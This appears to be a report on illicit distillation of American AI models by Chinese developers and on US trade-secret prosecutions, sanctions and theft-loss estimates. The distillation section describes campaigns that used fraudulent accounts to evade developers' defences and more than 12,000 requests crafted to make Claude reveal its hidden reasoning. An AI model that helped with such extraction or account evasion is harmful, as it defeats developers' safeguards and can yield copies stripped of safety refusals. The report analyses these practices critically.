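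An outsider usually sees only the teacher's text. The copier sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, and trains the student to predict each answer token by token, as if a person had written it. If the teacher wrote "rain", the loss is −log q("rain"), and the student learns nothing directly about the probability the teacher gave "snow". Averaged over many samples, this loss equals the earlier one (at a temperature of 1) plus a constant, so in principle both train the student towards the same result. But each position in the text now gives the copier only one sample from the teacher's probabilities instead of all of them, so the copier needs far more data.

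A teacher model can also grade the student model's outputs or generate practice tasks for it. American officials and companies use "distillation" for all of these practices, so their use of the term covers more than the 2015 method.

### What transfers, and why developers hide reasoning

A model's style is easy to copy from its answers. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters judged the imitations about as good as ChatGPT. More targeted tests showed that the imitations closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that their training examples did not cover. Broad knowledge is hard to copy this way because a model acquires it from trillions of words, and a set of answers contains only the facts that somebody asked about.

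Particular skills transfer much better. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which published its R1 model in January 2025, also trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1. One of these, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well, was less effective for a model this small. When DeepSeek trained the same base model that way, it solved 47 per cent.

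R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. The working is especially valuable to a copier because the answer to a contest problem may be a single number, from which a model can learn almost nothing about how to solve the problem. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model, and it outscored an early OpenAI reasoning model on some competition mathematics. The base model had already learned a lot of mathematics, so the examples probably improved its use of that knowledge more than they added to it.

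Many developers therefore show customers only a summary of the reasoning, or none. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one developer that tried to get around this by sending Claude, Anthropic's model, more than 12,000 test requests designed to reveal its reasoning. Claude rejected most of them, but enough succeeded for the developer to start a larger campaign. A copier can also ask a model to explain a finished answer, but the explanation may not match how the model reached the answer.

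A student trained only on good answers may not be able to recover from its own mistakes, which matters in long tasks. It may also lack the teacher's refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep safeguards such as those against helping to make biological weapons. This is plausible, because a student learns to refuse only if its training examples include refusals, and the copier chooses the examples. But a copier could add its own safeguards.

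### What a billion tokens cost

Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 at $3 per million tokens of prompts and $15 per million tokens of answers. At those prices, a billion tokens of answers, the length of several thousand novels, cost $15,000. Prompts of the same length would add $3,000.

Even in a very large campaign, the answers would cost little by the standards of frontier AI, and their price will not deter a well-funded company. If an average answer is 1,000 tokens, 13 million answers cost about $195,000 and 150 million cost about $2.25 million. Programming tasks can produce much longer answers, which would raise the cost, and shared subscriptions could lower it. The copier also has to pay for a capable base model, the chips to train it and the engineers to sort the answers.

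### What the American companies reported

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1. On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American developers, the Taipei Times reported. OpenAI said it had detected new methods of getting past its defences and linked some accounts to DeepSeek employees, according to a Reuters report in The News. In written testimony to the committee, Mahmood (2026) said the committee had already concluded in 2025 that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had created R1 using distillation that the committee, not a court, called "unlawful".

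On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each made up of a request and its answer.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Evidence Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Request data traced to specific researchers |
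| Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, programming, data analysis and computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming and use of software tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's product plans |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the total. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. An ordinary customer might also switch quickly to a better model, but probably not across a large group of fraudulent accounts.

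Anthropic said it was publishing "to make the evidence available", but the post describes the evidence without including the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies and used the findings to argue for tighter export controls on chips. However, it has direct access to its own logs, and it says other companies saw the same actors on their systems.

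In September Anthropic said it had disrupted further campaigns by seven developers based in China. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen models. That is about nine times the number it had attributed to the three developers combined in February.

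Anthropic also alleged that some developers had bought records of other people's conversations from resellers, or had secretly sent their own users' requests to Claude and kept the answers. If so, the people harmed include users who thought they were talking to a different model.

### What the September advisory adds

The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and two other developers, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. It describes distillation as the "critical core" of their model development.

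The advisory lists the American models that each company allegedly copied. It says, for example, that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Some details are inconsistent. The advisory says that DeepSeek used about a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, its general-purpose model. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. DeepSeek did publish later versions of V3, so the agencies may have merged several campaigns into one. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released as an open-weight model. These errors and oddities are reason not to treat every item on the lists as established, but they don't refute the main accusation.

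The advisory says that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and later repeats the point with "knowledge" in place of "awareness". Neither passage says that officials ordered the campaigns, paid for them or received the results. If the agencies used "likely" as American intelligence standards define it, they meant a 55 to 80 per cent chance that the government knew.

Chinese officials could have known about the distillation without directing it, and knowledge alone does not show that they tolerated it. After Anthropic's announcement in February, anyone could have learned of the allegation from the news. The agencies' claim would mean more if the officials had known earlier, and had known about the false accounts as well as the distillation. The wording of the claim does not make clear when they knew or whether they knew about the accounts. Governments also ordinarily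 have no duty to enforce a foreign company's terms of use.

Press coverage sometimes went further than the advisory's wording. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* described the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by leaders in Beijing, and as part of China's industrial policy. The advisory refers to awareness, which is a weaker claim than encouragement, and attributes the strategy to the companies and the Chinese AI sector. On the public evidence, this is commercial copying that the state may have tolerated, and it does not meet the definition of state-directed acquisition.

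### Denials, and the question of how much it explains

China's foreign ministry told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", according to AP's *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026). In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) reported for the state-run Global Times that the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, said the allegations had no legal basis, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The two replies reject the accusation in general terms but do not address the alleged fraudulent accounts.

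DeepSeek has given a narrower denial. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper in September 2025, the company's researchers told reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained some AI-written text. Their reply came before Anthropic's disclosure and does not cover Claude or DeepSeek's later models.

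Independent evidence supports the idea that R1 did not need a teacher model. Lewis Tunstall, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told *Nature* that he could not be certain DeepSeek had used no OpenAI reasoning. But DeepSeek had published its method in enough detail for other laboratories to try replicating it, and their attempts suggested that reinforcement learning was probably good enough without OpenAI's reasoning.

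An article on Just Security, a legal and policy site, takes the opposite view, saying it is now clear that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". If the American disclosures are accurate, they support that modest claim, but they do not show how much of the gains came from distillation. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains in programming, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. So the campaigns were big enough to matter, though Anthropic's experiments cannot measure how much the Chinese companies gained.

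DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If the 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February count averaged 1,000 tokens each, they came to 150 million tokens, or about one for every 100,000 used to train V3. That is too few to have supplied the model's general knowledge, but they could have helped in the later stages of training, where DeepSeek's own small student models needed only 800,000 examples. A large effect on programming skill is much more plausible for MiniMax and Alibaba, which had many millions of exchanges each. On Anthropic's numbers, "critical core" therefore seems too strong for DeepSeek, although DeepSeek may have collected far more from other companies.

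The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of distilled data. At $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would have added only $150,000. DeepSeek states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, which is probably a much larger omission. The agencies have a better case if by "true cost" they mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good examples without a teacher model.

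American officials do not fully agree about the results of distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has suggested that distilled models perform comparably to the originals only on selected benchmarks. But paying customers have reason to notice if a model works only on tests, and AP reports that Kimi K3 has been gaining users in the United States, where some see it as an efficient and cheaper alternative.

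### Whether it is theft

The companies' terms of use are contracts. OpenAI's terms have long given customers ownership of the answers they receive but forbidden them to use those answers to develop competing models. A customer who breaks that rule can lose the account and be sued for breach of contract, but breach of contract is not the same as trade secret theft. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had alleged breaches of "corporate law", but the allegations in the statement it quoted concern Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions.

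Trade-secret law is hard to apply to this kind of copying because a model's answers are not secret from the customer who receives them, and reverse engineering does not count as misappropriation. Copyright does little to protect the answers either, since American courts and the Copyright Office require a human author.

Developers do have a serious argument that distillation can misappropriate trade secrets. The law counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, and a company that opens accounts under false names has misrepresented itself. The amount copied may matter too. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used a program to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court held that taking enough quotes could misappropriate the secret database behind the site, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A distiller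 also collects answers in bulk, but those answers are not pieces of the model's weights in the way that the quotes were pieces of the database. Hidden reasoning looks like a better candidate for a trade secret because the developer deliberately withholds it.

Anthropic alleges that some resellers used stolen credit cards or another company's access keys, which is a crime whether or not distillation is legal. To charge the AI developer, prosecutors would still need evidence that it knew how its supplier got access.

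Critics in China and elsewhere see a double standard. CyberScoop points out that American AI companies are themselves defending lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers over training data. In one of those cases, in June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train models on books, but that this did not excuse its collection of pirated copies. His ruling suggests a similar distinction for distillation, which neither "theft" nor "common practice" fully describes. Training on another model's answers can be ordinary practice, but it is still wrong to obtain those answers by fraud, such as by opening thousands of false accounts.

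### Defences and the White House memorandum

A developer can refuse to sell in certain countries and check who its customers are. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups. It also monitors usage, since a request for help with data analysis looks normal until coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of nearly identical ones. Hiding the model's reasoning reduces what a copier can learn from accounts that escape these measures.

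The agencies also recommend that developers who suspect distillation subtly alter their models' answers to make them less useful for training. Honest customers flagged by mistake could then receive worse answers without knowing why. For example, if 10,000 of a service's ten million accounts belong to distillers, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one honest account in 200 would flag 9,000 distillers and about 50,000 honest customers. Developers can reduce such errors by combining several signals, but Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, described a general trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use. She judged the leading companies' efforts a mixed success.

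A copier can spread its requests across several companies, so each company may see only part of a campaign. The agencies therefore urge developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare what they find, and Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with others. Competitors that exchange information about customers must be careful not to break antitrust or privacy law.

The White House memorandum that Kratsios signed on 23 April 2026, known as NSTM-4, directs federal departments to share intelligence about distillation campaigns with American developers, help them strengthen their defences, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. It is a policy statement, not a binding regulation, as The Next Web noted, and it imposed no sanctions. The day before, a House committee had approved a bill that would authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to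 Deterrence*. China's embassy called the memorandum's accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes Kratsios's further argument that as defences improve, companies that build on distillation should have little confidence in their models. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese developers. The much larger campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba began the following month, which supports that doubt, although better detection may account for some of the increase.

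Defences can have an effect without stopping distillation altogether. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a November 2026 Reuters report that Moonshot had begun distilling Google and Meta models because OpenAI and Anthropic were shutting it out. If the report is right, OpenAI and Anthropic made their own models harder to copy, and Moonshot turned to their competitors' models instead.

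## Proving state direction and punishing it

To convict someone of economic espionage, American prosecutors have to prove that the defendant intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government, and the best evidence is usually in that government's country. Since 2018 Chinese law has forbidden people and organisations in China to give evidence to foreign criminal investigators without official approval, so if Chinese officials ordered a theft, their own government would decide whether evidence of the order could be handed over.

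American intelligence agencies may have their own evidence of state direction, such as an intercepted call, but prosecutors cannot use it freely. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge may let prosecutors give the defence a summary in place of a secret document. If the judge decides a fair trial requires the document itself, the government must hand it over or risk having the charge dismissed, and an agency protecting a source may prefer dismissal. Foreign officials have therefore probably ordered more thefts than courts have attributed to them, though outsiders cannot tell how many more.

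Ordinary business motives make state direction even harder to prove. State-owned companies, local government funds and public universities are among the biggest customers and investors in Chinese technology, and a business plan for the Chinese market often mentions some of them. Linwei Ding's plan did, and the judge who threw out his espionage convictions in August 2026 concluded that he was only hoping to make money from the state. The Justice Department is appealing that ruling, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

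Juries do sometimes find a link to a foreign state. One convicted Ji Wang, an expert on fibre lasers, of two counts of economic espionage and one of attempted economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fiber laser expert convicted by a federal jury of economic espionage*. Prosecutors said that when Wang took his employer's files, he was already negotiating with Chinese government bodies about a fibre business and had applied to the Thousand Talents Plan a few weeks earlier. Ding, by contrast, applied to a talent programme only after his main uploads.

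### A white pigment and its buyers

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, plastics and paper. The American chemical company DuPont made it by the chloride route, which Chinese companies had struggled to master. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Prosecution of Chinese State-Owned Enterprise for Trade Secrets Theft* (2012) quotes the indictment's claim that China had "publicly identified" developing this technology as a scientific and economic policy, though such a policy alone did little to prove that the state had directed any theft.

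Walter Liew, an engineer in California, recruited former DuPont employees. Between 1998 and 2011 he allegedly signed contracts worth about $28 million with companies in the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned metals producer, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case—With Prejudice*. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit reversed his convictions for witness tampering but upheld those for espionage.

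Liew's own letters linked him to the Chinese government. He described a 1991 banquet in Beijing at which a senior official, Luo Gan, thanked him and gave him "directives". He also wrote that China had let him know it urgently needed the chloride-route technology. Liew was trying to win contracts and had good reason to exaggerate his connections. But the jury had to decide whether he meant to benefit the Chinese state, and even an exaggerated claim can be nearly as damaging on that question as evidence of a genuine order.

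In 2012 prosecutors also charged Pangang and three subsidiaries, the first time they had used the Economic Espionage Act against a company owned by the Chinese government. It took 14 years to bring them to trial. Judges repeatedly rejected prosecutors' attempts to serve a summons through an American affiliate, which helped prompt a change in the federal rules in 2016. Pangang then claimed the immunity from prosecution that foreign states have. The Ninth Circuit rejected one version of this argument in 2021 because the Chinese government did not directly own a majority stake in the companies, and another in 2025 because the companies had not shown that they worked like a government agency. The espionage statute defines a foreign instrumentality much more loosely, as Sidley explains, so a company's ties to a government can be close enough to support an espionage charge without giving it immunity.

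The trial opened on 7 July 2026. On 13 July prosecutors dropped every charge "with prejudice", which means they can never bring the charges again. They gave no reason. Former prosecutors called this exceptionally rare, according to the Daily Journal's *DOJ's midtrial exit from Pangang case raises questions, former prosecutors say* (2026).

In an interview with Todd (2026), in *Litigators of the Week*, Pangang's lawyers said they had chosen not to dispute much of the evidence about Liew. They argued instead that he had repeatedly told Pangang he could lawfully transfer the technology, that Pangang had believed him, and that he had hidden the theft. One of the lawyers, Bob Feldman, thought the government may have given up because the judge's pretrial rulings had restricted its case, the first cross-examinations had exposed weaknesses, and the evidence was old. Feldman was on the winning side,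 but his account fits the timing.

The government had also disclosed FBI interview notes late, after telling the court they did not exist. David Ryan, a lawyer quoted in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal* (2026), called this "a pretty significant unforced error". He cautioned against treating it as the cause of the dismissal, because the substance of such notes usually appears in the FBI's formal reports.

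The two outcomes are compatible because Liew knew where the technology came from, and prosecutors had to show separately that Pangang also knew. State ownership gave them an obvious beneficiary but did not prove this. The dismissal does not establish that Pangang bought the technology in good faith, since neither the judge nor the jury ruled on that question.

### Memory chips from Micron

The Micron case ended in much the same way. In 2018 prosecutors charged the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, a Chinese state-backed company called Fujian Jinhua, and three former employees of the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, America's largest maker of memory chips. UMC had agreed to develop memory technology for Jinhua, which was building a factory complex in Fujian for about $6 billion. UMC hired engineers from Micron, and some of them brought Micron's files with them.

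In October 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to cooperate. Prosecutors dropped the espionage charge. The evidence against UMC was strong because its own employees had held the files, and some had tried to hide material when Taiwanese investigators searched its offices in 2017. UMC also risked losing American customers and suppliers, and the plea did not require it to admit anything about the Chinese government.

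In February 2024, after a trial without a jury, Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua of economic espionage and the other charges. She found that prosecutors had not proved that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, Bloomberg reported. Prosecutors could trace the files to UMC but could not prove that they reached Jinhua, which was going to use the technology. Because the theft was not proved, the question of whether it benefited the Chinese state did not affect the verdict.

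American prosecutors have had more success against Chinese companies in cases that did not depend on the Chinese government. They convicted Sinovel, and the radio maker Hytera was fined $50 million for conspiring to steal technology from Motorola. On 24 November 2026, a Brooklyn jury convicted the telecoms company Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*). Prosecutors told the jury about source code copied from a competitor and a robotic arm that a Huawei worker took from another company's laboratory.

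The Huawei jurors rejected the most ambitious charge, racketeering conspiracy. Huawei's lawyer said the government had built a false story out of isolated misconduct and the company would appeal. Even if the convictions stand, they concern what Huawei did for itself. Prosecutors did not charge economic espionage, so the verdict does not settle whether any official asked Huawei to steal.

### The China Initiative

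The Justice Department announced the China Initiative on 1 November 2018, the same day as the Micron charges. The department told prosecutors to prioritise trade-secret theft linked to China and to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", such as researchers in universities. By the department's count, about 80 per cent of its economic espionage cases alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60 per cent of its trade-secret cases had some connection to China.

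The department never publicly defined what made a case part of the initiative, so *MIT Technology Review* compiled its own database. By December 2021 it had found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, but that figure makes the initiative look worse than it was, because many defendants were in China and could not be arrested, and others were still awaiting trial. Although the initiative was aimed at economic espionage, only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge of espionage or trade secret theft under the Economic Espionage Act.

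Many of the other cases accused academics of hiding Chinese jobs or funding from universities and grant agencies, and several of these collapsed:

- Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to go on trial under the initiative. An FBI agent admitted in court to having given the university false information about Hu's links to the Chinese military. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 a judge acquitted him.
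- Prosecutors accused Gang Chen of MIT of concealing Chinese ties in a grant application. They dropped the case in January 2022 after learning that the Department of Energy had not required him to disclose them.
- A jury convicted Feng Tao of the University of Kansas on four counts in 2022. The trial judge threw out three, and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024.
- In July 2021 prosecutors dropped charges against five visiting researchers whom they had accused of lying about military ties on visa applications.

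Not every academic case failed; a jury convicted Charles Lieber, for example. The initiative also produced convictions for theft on behalf of a state, including that of Xiaorong You, a chemist who stole formulas for the coatings inside drinks cans. But in the failed cases, the government had treated undisclosed foreign ties as a sign of espionage, and a researcher may fail to list a Chinese appointment for many reasons unrelated to theft.

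The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States in the winter of 2021–22. Yu Xie and colleagues published the results in 2023. About 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as researchers, 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 per cent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. Worried academics may have been more likely to respond, and many people who think about leaving never do.

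The same study also counted actual moves, using the addresses on scientific papers. The number of scientists of Chinese descent who left American institutions rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share of them who went to China rose from about half to two-thirds. The initiative cannot be the only cause, because the trend began long before 2018, China was offering better salaries and laboratories, and the pandemic disrupted travel and visas. But given the survey results, fear of investigation probably contributed. If so, a programme meant to keep expertise from reaching China led some scientists to take theirs there legally.

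Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, ended the initiative in February 2022. He said his review had found no evidence of bias and that genuine national-security concerns had driven the academic cases. But he accepted that grouping cases under China's name had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to that country. The policy that replaced the initiative also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea, and Olsen promised closer supervision of cases about grant disclosures. His defence answers the charge that prosecutors chose defendants by ancestry, but it does not explain why so many weak cases got as far as they did.

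### Sanctions without a conviction

The US government can also punish foreign companies without taking them to court. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, requires the president to report to Congress at least once a year, naming foreign people and organisations involved in significant thefts of American trade secrets. The text in the U.S. Code covers anyone who:

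- knowingly engaged in such a theft or benefited from it
- provided significant financial, material or technological support for it
- is owned or controlled by someone in either of those groups, or acted on their behalf
- is the chief executive or a board member of an organisation in one of those groups.

The theft must have happened on or after 5 January 2023. It must also have contributed materially to a significant threat to American national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, or be reasonably likely to result in one. A foreign government does not have to be involved. "Knowingly" also covers someone who should have known, which is easier to prove than the actual knowledge or intent that prosecutors usually must show.

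The president must impose at least five of twelve listed penalties on an organisation, such as freezing its property in the United States or barring Americans from investing in it. For an individual, both a property freeze and a visa ban are mandatory. The president can waive these penalties in the national interest. The act gives no power to block imports of goods, so the government would need another law to stop a sanctioned company from selling Americans products based on a stolen secret.

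The government first used the act on 24 February 2026, against the Russian broker that had bought the code Peter Williams stole. The State Department listed Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The department said Zelenyuk had probably set up the affiliate partly to get around sanctions on Russian bank accounts. The new act added little in practice, because the Treasury sanctioned all three the same day under an older order on malicious hacking, which froze their property and barred Americans from dealing with them.

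In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Ding: his company Zhisuan, the startup programme MiraclePlus, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), a blog post that reproduces entries from the Treasury's list, shows that MiraclePlus's two investment funds received the same five penalties as Operation Zero, which are a property freeze, a ban on American investment, and limits on loans, foreign exchange and bank transfers. The government allowed some transactions to continue until 19 January 2027 to let partners wind down their dealings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

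These penalties could matter more to MiraclePlus than to a Russian broker that pays in cryptocurrency, because investment funds need banks and investors. According to ABC News, China's commerce ministry said the measures severely harmed Chinese companies' legitimate rights and again denied that the country's AI progress came from theft.

Sanctions let officials skip the hardest parts of a trial, and critics can fairly object that the government is using them to punish what it cannot prove. The objection is weakest for the thefts, because Williams pleaded guilty and a jury convicted Ding of theft. It is stronger for the organisations on the list. No court has considered whether MiraclePlus knew, or should have known, that Ding had Google's files when it backed his company. Ding had finished his main uploads by then. Many of them date from 2022, before the period the act covers, so the finding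 has to be based on what he took later.

The case of Fujian Jinhua shows that an export listing can harm a company much as a heavy sentence would, before any verdict. The Commerce Department restricted exports to Jinhua in October 2018, more than five years before Chesney acquitted it. American equipment suppliers withdrew their staff, UMC stopped work on the joint project, and the factory lost most of its prospects. The department said it acted because Jinhua's production could threaten an American supplier of chips for military systems. That is a judgment about risk, so the acquittal did not directly contradict it.

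A listed company can sue or ask the government to remove it from the list. American judges usually defer to the executive on national security, but in 2021 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from treating the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company because the evidence was too weak. The chance to seek review makes sanctions defensible as a way to protect American companies from dealing with likely beneficiaries of theft. But sanctions are poor evidence of state direction, since officials can impose them without finding that a state directed the theft. MiraclePlus's listing therefore adds nothing to what is known about the Chinese government's role in Ding's case.

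### The FBI's capacity and the case for deterrence

Prosecutions and sanctions depend on investigators, and the number the FBI has for this work is disputed. In October 2025 Senator Mark Warner published figures showing that nearly a quarter of the bureau's agents were working on immigration enforcement, with a higher share in the largest offices. In March 2026 CNN, citing unnamed sources, reported that the FBI had dismissed about a dozen people from a counterintelligence team that monitored Iranian threats. The bureau says its counterintelligence work remains strong, and its director, Kash Patel, has pointed to a rise in arrests.

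The evidence on both sides is inconclusive. Warner's figures do not show how many of the reassigned agents had worked on counterintelligence, and the loss of an Iran team is weak evidence about Chinese cases. Espionage investigations can take years, and an arrest in 2026 may rest on work done in 2023, so if experienced agents have left, the effects might not show up in court for several years. Capacity also depends on how well agents are prepared, as well as how many there are. Better-prepared agents might have avoided the false information in Hu's case or the late notes in Pangang's.

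Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity, and the likelihood here seems low. Suppose, for illustration, that one thief in twenty is convicted and serves 18 months, the sentence Hao Zhang received for taking Avago's filter technology. Averaged over all thieves, that is about 27 days in prison each, which is little compared with a job offer like the $1.7 million contract that Sinovel gave Dejan Karabasevic. Even if one in four were convicted, the average would be less than five months.

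The threat of punishment is most credible to people and companies with something to lose within reach of the law, such as an engineer who lives in California or a chipmaker with American customers. It is much weaker for people abroad who commission or buy stolen material. Of the seven Hytera employees indicted in 2021, one has pleaded guilty and the other six were still wanted in March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). Years of American restrictions did not stop Huawei from growing elsewhere. Xu Yanjun's arrest probably made other MSS officers more careful about travelling to countries that extradite to the United States, but his early release in a prisoner exchange will have reassured them somewhat.

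Public accusations can also influence a government. The best evidence is that Chinese hacking fell after the United States indicted Chinese army officers in 2014, though the indictment was probably not the only cause and the fall did not last. Punishment therefore seems to deter insiders and companies that need American business modestly, and to restrain states only occasionally and temporarily.

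## What stolen technology is worth to the state that gets it

Indictments and sanctions are more likely to restrain a government that gains little from theft. Most published figures don't measure that gain, because they estimate what victims lose. A government that steals technology saves what it would otherwise have spent buying or inventing it, and benefits from having it sooner. If its engineers cannot use the material, it gains nothing, however much the victim spent developing it. If it sells only in markets the victim cannot enter, it may gain a lot while the victim loses almost nothing.

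### The $600 billion estimate

The most widely quoted estimate of American losses from intellectual property theft is $225 billion to $600 billion a year. It comes from the IP Commission (2017), a private group chaired by a former director of national intelligence and a former ambassador to China. The components below are from its report, except the high figure for counterfeits, which is from Wiseman (2017), *Counterfeiters, hackers cost US up to $600 billion a year*.

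| Component | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit goods | $29 billion | $41 billion | An assumption that a fifth of counterfeits replace a genuine sale |
| Pirated software | $18 billion | $18 billion | 0.1 per cent of US GDP |
| Trade secrets | $180 billion | $540 billion | 1 to 3 per cent of US GDP |

Trade secrets make up about four-fifths of the low total and nine-tenths of the high one, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the range of 1 to 3 per cent. The commission took that range from a 2014 study by the accounting firm PwC and CREATe, a non-profit that helps companies protect their secrets. The study took estimates of what other illicit activities cost, such as fraud, corruption and black markets, and assumed that trade secret theft cost a similar share of GDP, without counting thefts. In *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft*, CREATe's head, Passman (2014),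 told a Senate subcommittee that the calculation was "notoriously difficult", and that the problem was massive "whatever the exact number".

Dan Ciuriak and Maria Ptashkina (2021), economists writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, found little to support PwC and CREATe's method of estimating trade secret theft from the scale of other illicit activities. Those activities have nothing obvious in common with trade secret theft except that they are illegal. PwC and CREATe listed eight of them and based their range of 1 to 3 per cent of GDP on the four that fell within it. The United States spends about 2.5 per cent of its GDP on research and development, so at the top of the range the secrets stolen each year would be worth more than the country's annual research spending. That is hard to believe, though possible, since a secret can be worth more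 than it cost to develop. American courts award victims about $100 million a year, less than 0.06 per cent of the low estimate.

Ciuriak and Ptashkina suggest a comparison with retail losses instead. American shops lose about 1.62 per cent of their stock to shoplifting, dishonest staff and similar causes. Applying that rate to the $128.75 billion that foreigners paid to use American intellectual property in 2019 gives about $2 billion. This estimate is hardly firmer than the one it replaces, because companies seldom license their most valuable secrets, and no one has shown that they lose secrets at the rate shops lose stock. But the two comparisons both sound plausible and give answers that differ by a factor of more than 80, which is a good reason not to rely on either.

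The commission also pointed out that an official estimate of $400 billion a year for hacking fell within its range, but the range is so wide that this agreement means little. None of these totals separates theft by foreign governments from theft by domestic competitors. *The Effects of Foreign IP Theft on U.S. Firms and Innovation*, by the economists Glennon, Gross and Sheer, concluded that "we know very little" about foreign theft despite the attention it gets.

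### What East Germany gained

The best measurement of what a state gains from stolen technology comes from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, kept a database of the information its informants sent home. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, combined these records with output data for East and West German industries. An earlier working paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), gives the method in full, but its estimates differ somewhat from those in the published article.

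The database covers 189,725 scientific and technical items that 2,968 informants delivered between 1968 and 1989. Stasi staff recorded the date, the source and some keywords for each item. Half the informants delivered no more than four items, but one at the East German embassy in Washington delivered 5,344. Companies could request material, much as Soviet ministries did. In 1986 the head of the optics maker Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip, and in 1988 informants supplied some of what he had requested.

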